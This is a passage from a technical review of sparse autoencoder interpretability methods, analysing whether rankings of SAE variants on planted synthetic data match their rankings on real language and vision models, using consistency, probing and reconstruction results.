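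Two SAEs with low agreement could both be correct. If a model has more features than each SAE has latents, each SAE could learn a different selection of those features. If the model had 78,000 features, two random selections of 32,768 would share about 42 per cent of their features on average.

Paulo and Belrose's further runs rule out the simplest version of this explanation. They trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160m, and about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched. Either the model has a very large number of rare features and each SAE finds a few of them, or many latents result from the random initialization. The unmatched latents included many rare ones, and some had good descriptions, but neither fact shows which possibility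 is correct, since random encoders can also produce latents that are easy to describe.

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to compare SAE types. In Chanin's comparison of similar Matryoshka SAEs, the training seed accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in sparse probing scores at k = 1, and the variant for 5 per cent. On the same score, the fully trained BatchTopK SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, about three times what Chanin found by repeating the test on one SAE. With that much variation, if only one SAE of each type is trained, a difference of less than 0.07 is weak evidence of a difference between the types.

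## Whether the order on planted data matches the order on real models

Most studies rank their methods only on planted data or only on real models. Comparing a planted ranking from one paper with a real-model ranking from another is risky, because differences in width, L0 and tuning can affect whether the rankings agree. *Beyond SAEs* ran the same seven methods on both kinds of data, so its two rankings can be compared more directly.

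### Seven methods on planted and real activations

The real activations came from two language models (layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and of Pythia-160m) and two vision models (CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2). All four have 768-dimensional activations, like the planted data. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 atoms, the L0 was about 32, 64 or 128, and each method ran with three seeds.

One of the seven methods, iSAE, is new here. It is a TopK variant that ranks coefficients by absolute value, so they can be negative. It also penalises dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction.

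Nobody knows the true features of these models, so the paper measures consistency between runs with different seeds instead. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine between the atoms of two runs, matched one to one. Code consistency is the average correlation between the matched atoms' coefficients. In the table, the planted columns show recovery averaged over the eight settings with 3,072 or 6,144 features. The real columns show consistency averaged over all four models, all widths and all values of L0.

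| Method | Planted: dictionary cosine | Planted: code MCC | Real: dictionary consistency | Real: code consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| TopK | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| ReLU | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| iSAE | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

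For codes, the planted and real orders nearly agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 across seven methods, above the 0.79 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level (two-sided). Without ConSDL, the authors' own method, the correlation is 0.89, which is still just significant for six methods.

For dictionaries, the correlation is 0.04. Matching pursuit SAEs and iSAE had the lowest planted recovery but came second and third in consistency on the real models.

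The planted data give a reason to distrust that second place. When firing rates were fairly unequal, matching pursuit dictionaries from different seeds had a cosine of 0.60 to 0.64 with each other but only 0.25 with the true features, so the runs agreed on wrong directions. Their codes had a consistency of only about 0.1 between runs and matched the true codes about as poorly.

Duplicate atoms can also inflate dictionary consistency. On the real models, 24 per cent of matching pursuit atoms were dead or duplicates. Removing near-duplicates from a version of ConSDL that lacked the penalty on similar atoms lowered its dictionary consistency from 0.85 to 0.78 on CLIP.

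*Beyond SAEs* defends using consistency in place of recovery because the two correlate across its runs on planted data. The Pearson correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But both figures pool easy and hard settings, and harder settings lower both recovery and consistency, so the correlations would be high even if consistency ranked the methods poorly within each setting.

The agreement on codes also depends on averaging, because the order of the methods changes across the planted data. Matching pursuit SAEs had the highest code MCC of the seven methods (0.98) with 6,144 equally frequent features, but the second lowest (0.04) when firing rates were most unequal. The orders in these two settings are uncorrelated (−0.04).

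Individually, the eight planted settings correlate with the real order of code consistency at between 0.43 and 0.93. The correlation is highest at the second most unequal level of firing rates for both dictionary sizes. That level may be the most realistic one, but choosing it because it matches the real order would be circular.

### Probing gives a different order

The paper also reports sparse probing results for the largest dictionaries, at an L0 of about 128. The table shows the results with five latents per probe. The language scores are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over the 113 tasks of sae-probes, where guessing scores 0.5. The vision scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six data sets, and are not comparable with the language scores.

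| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| iSAE | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

ConSDL's large lead on planted data disappears on real models. The methods' ranking by code MCC on planted data has a correlation of about 0.35 with their ranking on vision models and 0.1 with their ranking on language models. With one latent per probe, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.37. With seven methods, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

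Probing may not be sensitive enough to detect a better dictionary. Apart from matching pursuit, the methods score within 0.02 of one another on both language models. An SAE with random weights also scores fairly well, so a much better dictionary could raise the score only slightly. The methods differ more in code consistency, but two runs can agree because they make the same error. Whether the order on planted data matches the order on real models therefore depends on which real-model score one trusts.

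Even on consistency, ConSDL's lead is smaller than on planted data and varies by model. Its codes scored 0.82 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.75 for the best SAEs, but 0.77 on Pythia-160m, compared with 0.76 for the ReLU SAE. The authors suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, more unequal frequencies or structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. Their tuning also helped ReLU and ConSDL, because for those two methods they chose the sparsity setting near each target L0 that had the highest product of dictionary consistency and usable atoms.

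### Finer concepts or absorption

On CLIP, the largest ConSDL dictionary contained about 9,000 atoms that recurred across seeds, compared with 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. *Beyond SAEs* interprets the extra atoms as finer concepts. For example, one atom in the smallest ConSDL dictionary responded to golden retrievers, while the largest dictionary had six related atoms for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Each of the six had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original atom and about 0.5 with the other five.

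Absorption would produce almost the same numbers. An atom that blends a parent feature equally with one child has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, and two such atoms with different children have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The six atoms could therefore be real sub-concepts that share a direction, or blends that each contain the parent.

Planted data with a hierarchy of features could help separate the two explanations. If ConSDL absorbs features, the parent's atom should switch off when a child is present. The features in the paper's planted data fire independently, so ConSDL's near-perfect recovery there is not evidence for or against absorption.

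### Matryoshka, TopK and BatchTopK

Two planted data sets rank Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in opposite orders, and some evidence from real models supports each order. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs detect features better but reconstruct the data less well. Karvonen and colleagues reported a similar pattern on SAEBench, mainly with SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on standard measures such as reconstruction but much better on tests of how well latents separate concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary width.

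In *Beyond SAEs*, BatchTopK recovered the dictionary and codes better than Matryoshka in all eight planted-data settings in the table. It also scored higher on every real-model average. Its code consistency was 0.65 against Matryoshka's 0.51, and its single-latent probing scores were 0.73 against 0.72 on Pythia-160m and 0.75 against 0.74 on GPT-2 Small.

The planted features form hierarchies in SynthSAEBench but not in *Beyond SAEs*, which may explain why their results on planted data disagree. This difference cannot explain the disagreement on real models, since the language models in both cases presumably contain hierarchies. The real-model comparisons also use different models, widths and scores. SAEBench's tests of separation include SCR and TPP, which did poorly in Chanin's audit, and an SAE may get a low consistency score because it learns different but equally valid features on each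 run.

Absorption is a clearer case of transfer. Bussmann and colleagues' nested loss prevented it on their planted tree of features and reduced it in Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b. The planted test predicted how a particular error would change, which is more specific than predicting overall rank.

TopK matched or beat BatchTopK in all eight planted settings, and its codes were slightly more consistent on the real models (0.69 against 0.65). The two tied on language-model probing with five latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. None of these differences is as large as the one in the 3,200-feature test, where TopK recovered nearly every feature and BatchTopK hardly any.

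### JumpReLU, gated and ReLU SAEs

JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs are almost tied on SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count this as a match with language models, where researchers had already considered both state of the art. That earlier judgement doesn't show that the two tie on a single set of tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned JumpReLU for the benchmark, which affects the size of the gap between the two on planted data.

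For the older ReLU design, whether the two orders match depends on whether one compares reconstruction or the latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported that gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction, on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Human raters found the two designs' latents about equally interpretable. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B at least as well as gated and TopK SAEs at the same L0. Ratings by people and a language model showed no loss of interpretability.

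On SynthSAEBench, JumpReLU's F1 was about 0.25 higher than the standard L1 SAE's at an L0 of 20. Human ratings of the gated SAEs show no difference that large, but they are a poor way to detect one. Raters who read texts that activate a latent can spot false activations, but they don't see the texts on which the latent should have fired and did not.

In *Beyond SAEs*, the order of the probing scores depends on the model. With one latent, the ReLU SAE scored 0.70 on Pythia-160m, below TopK's 0.72 and BatchTopK's 0.73. On both vision models, it scored slightly higher than the other two. On planted data, whether ReLU or TopK ranks higher also depends on the number of features and how often they fire.

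### Board games as a middle case

A model trained on game transcripts provides a middle case between planted and real data. The network learns its own representation of the game, as any real model would, but researchers know the state of the board at every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on chess and Othello models and looked for latents that detect facts such as "there is a knight on F3".

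The study used two scores. Coverage takes the best F1 that any latent achieves for each board property and averages these values over the properties. Board reconstruction selects latents that detect a property with high precision and measures how well they predict the whole board in new games. Gated SAEs and SAEs trained with p-annealing both did better than standard L1 SAEs. P-annealing, which the study introduced, gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active latents.

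This agrees with the result on planted data for JumpReLU, which computes the same kind of function as a gated SAE and also beat the standard L1 SAE on F1. However, the agreement covers only one pair of designs. The study predates BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, so it cannot settle the disputes about them.

A list of board properties is also an incomplete record of a network's features, because the network may compute useful features that aren't on the list and may represent the listed ones in another form. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that an Othello model represents squares as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, which linear probes for "black" and "white" had missed. An SAE that learned the network's own features would score badly against labels that didn't match them.

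### Matching pursuit SAEs and ICA

On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but learn poor features. Chanin's 2025 post, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, had already reported the same pattern on language models, with good reconstruction but poor SAEBench scores. Chanin also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, so an independent check is useful.

*Beyond SAEs* compares matching pursuit SAEs with other methods on real models, and their ranking depends on the type of model. Matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest probing scores on both language models, with 0.67 for a single latent against 0.70 to 0.75 for the other methods. On both vision models, they had the highest scores with five latents. The vision results suggest that exploiting overlap between features does not always damage the latents.

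The number of steps may have contributed to the poor language scores. These SAEs were trained with 10 or 32 steps per input, but at test time they continued until they reached the target L0. At an L0 of 128, most of the selected atoms therefore came from steps beyond those used in training. The vision SAEs had the same mismatch and still did well, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of SAEs with ICA on a language model, Pythia-70m. Under automated interpretation, SAE features were more interpretable on average than directions from ICA or PCA. In the 256-dimensional shopping-habit experiment, by contrast, single ICA components matched the habits better than typical SAE latents did.

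The number of features may explain the difference. ICA had enough components for every shopping habit, but a language model probably has far more features than its 512 or 768 dimensions, so each ICA component might have to blend several features, which would make it harder to describe. A user who wants a few hundred components that barely change between runs may still reasonably prefer ICA to an SAE with thousands of latents.

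### Sparse coding on GPT-2 and other models

O'Neill and colleagues found the clearest change of order between planted and real data. On planted data, sparse coding recovered codes better than the MLP encoder, which was slightly better than the plain SAE. They then trained all three types on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 atoms. For sparse coding, they used the locally competitive algorithm with 100 inference steps per batch.

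They scored 500 features from each method by automated interpretation, using F1 to measure the accuracy of the predictions. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o described each feature from the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and from the output words that it made more or less likely.

| Method | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead atoms | Median interpretability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
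| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP was ahead of the SAE on both kinds of data. Sparse coding fell from first place to level with the SAE.

O'Neill and colleagues think poor training probably explains sparse coding's result, since they had not optimised their implementation for an experiment of this size. The other figures in the table fit this explanation, as sparse coding had the highest error and used only about half as many atoms per input as the SAE. The number of atoms counted also depends on the cut-off below which a coefficient is treated as zero, here 0.00001. All three methods had the same L1 penalty, which may not suit them equally.

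The interpretability scores also call for caution. Each test contained at least five activating and five non-activating examples. If the numbers were equal, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.67, so a median of 0.6 does not show that a description was useful. O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, but the maximum for 1,500 features is 1,499, the number of observations minus one. They may have counted several observations per feature, which would overstate the significance. A gap of 0.2 between medians is still hard to attribute to chance with 500 features per method.

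Barin-Pacela and colleagues report a more favourable result: solving for each code with a learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight of their probing data sets for Gemma-2-2b. On Pythia-70m, it was the only unsupervised method that did better than a probe on the raw activations. Sparse coding also led in their small planted tests but failed to recover the dictionary in the larger ones, so the planted results did not clearly predict a win on a model as large as Gemma.

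*Beyond SAEs* tried to include this method, DL-FISTA, in its comparison but could not get stable results. Its test of ConSDL's components suggests why. The table shows results on Pythia-160m with 12,288 atoms and an L0 between 108 and 133.

| Version | Dead atoms | Duplicate atoms | Explained variance | Dictionary consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding alone | 9,767 | 2,144 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
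| With refitting | 0 | 3,191 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| With similarity penalty | 8,652 | 239 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| With both (ConSDL) | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Without refitting, the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients used to train the dictionary, and on Pythia-160m most atoms died. On CLIP, sparse coding alone left no atoms dead, but it produced 9,270 duplicates. Two implementations of sparse coding can therefore differ more than sparse coding and an SAE do. The rank of "sparse coding" on planted data is little help in predicting its rank on a real model unless both tests use the same implementation.

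### SynthSAEBench's argument for transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a general case that performance on their benchmark transfers to language models. They list five patterns that researchers had seen on language models and that their planted data reproduce:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs have poor latents despite good reconstruction.
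- SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

Two of these patterns would probably appear on almost any planted data. Letting more latents fire usually catches more of a feature's true appearances and adds more false ones. A probe trained on the right labels should beat a latent that learned without them. Finding these patterns therefore adds little support for the claim that the order on planted data matches the order on real models, although their absence would have been worrying.

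The other three concern separate parts of the ranking of SAE types, and the evidence for them on real models is uneven. *Beyond SAEs* supports the matching pursuit pattern on language models but not the Matryoshka one. The tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is the hardest to check because the answer depends heavily on what counts as a tie.

All five patterns had also been reported before the benchmark existed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that these cause problems for SAEs. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy for a language model. Someone who knows which results to expect can design unrealistic data that reproduces them, even without intending to tune the data to fit.

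Comparing only a few methods further weakens the evidence that a match provides. Five SAE types can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match with the order on real models would have a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 1.7 per cent. Swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 10/120, or 8.3 per cent, so only a perfect match is significant at the 5 per cent level. The cited evidence does not include a ranking of all five types on real models by a single score.

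The order on planted data is also in dispute. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka ranked last of four. If width or training settings can reverse the order on identical data, a match between one order on planted data and one on real models could be a coincidence of the settings chosen.

A prediction made in advance would be more convincing, and one can be drawn from the benchmark. On the planted data, more overlap between features improved reconstruction only for matching pursuit SAEs. Features should overlap less in wider language models, unless the number of features grows fast enough to offset the extra dimensions, so the reconstruction lead of matching pursuit SAEs should shrink there. Researchers could test this on models of different widths with the same training settings.

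### Failure on planted data as a warning

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's weaker claim, that the benchmark is a lower-bound test, can hold even if the two orders differ. They recommend using the benchmark to try out designs quickly, then testing the designs on language models.

Some failures on planted data also appeared on real models, so the planted results would have been useful warnings. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that DL-FISTA learned worse dictionaries on larger planted problems, and plain sparse coding later lost most of its atoms on Pythia-160m. Matching pursuit SAEs learned poor features on SynthSAEBench and did poorly in probing tests on both language models.

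Poor results on planted data have also failed to carry over to real models. In *Beyond SAEs*, a TopK SAE learned almost nothing about 12,288 equally frequent planted features, but TopK SAEs with the same number of latents tied for the best five-latent probing score on both language models. Lenient probes cannot fully explain this. TopK's codes also agreed well across seeds, at 0.69 on Pythia-160m and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small when averaged over the three widths, and two nearly random dictionaries would not produce such similar codes.

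The planted problem was probably harder for TopK than the real one. Every planted feature was rare, whereas a language model has some very common features that an SAE can learn early. The 3,200-feature data have barely enough dimensions for recovery, so they may also have made BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs look worse than they would on a real model.

A method's failure on planted data is a more serious warning about real models if it persists with less crowded features, different firing rates and longer training. The warning is also stronger if another method succeeds on the same data, which shows that the data contain enough information. The matching pursuit result on SynthSAEBench meets most of these conditions, because Matryoshka SAEs did much better on the same inputs and the gap persisted across changes in correlation, hierarchy and firing rates. Even so, the failure did not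 carry over to probing on the two vision models.
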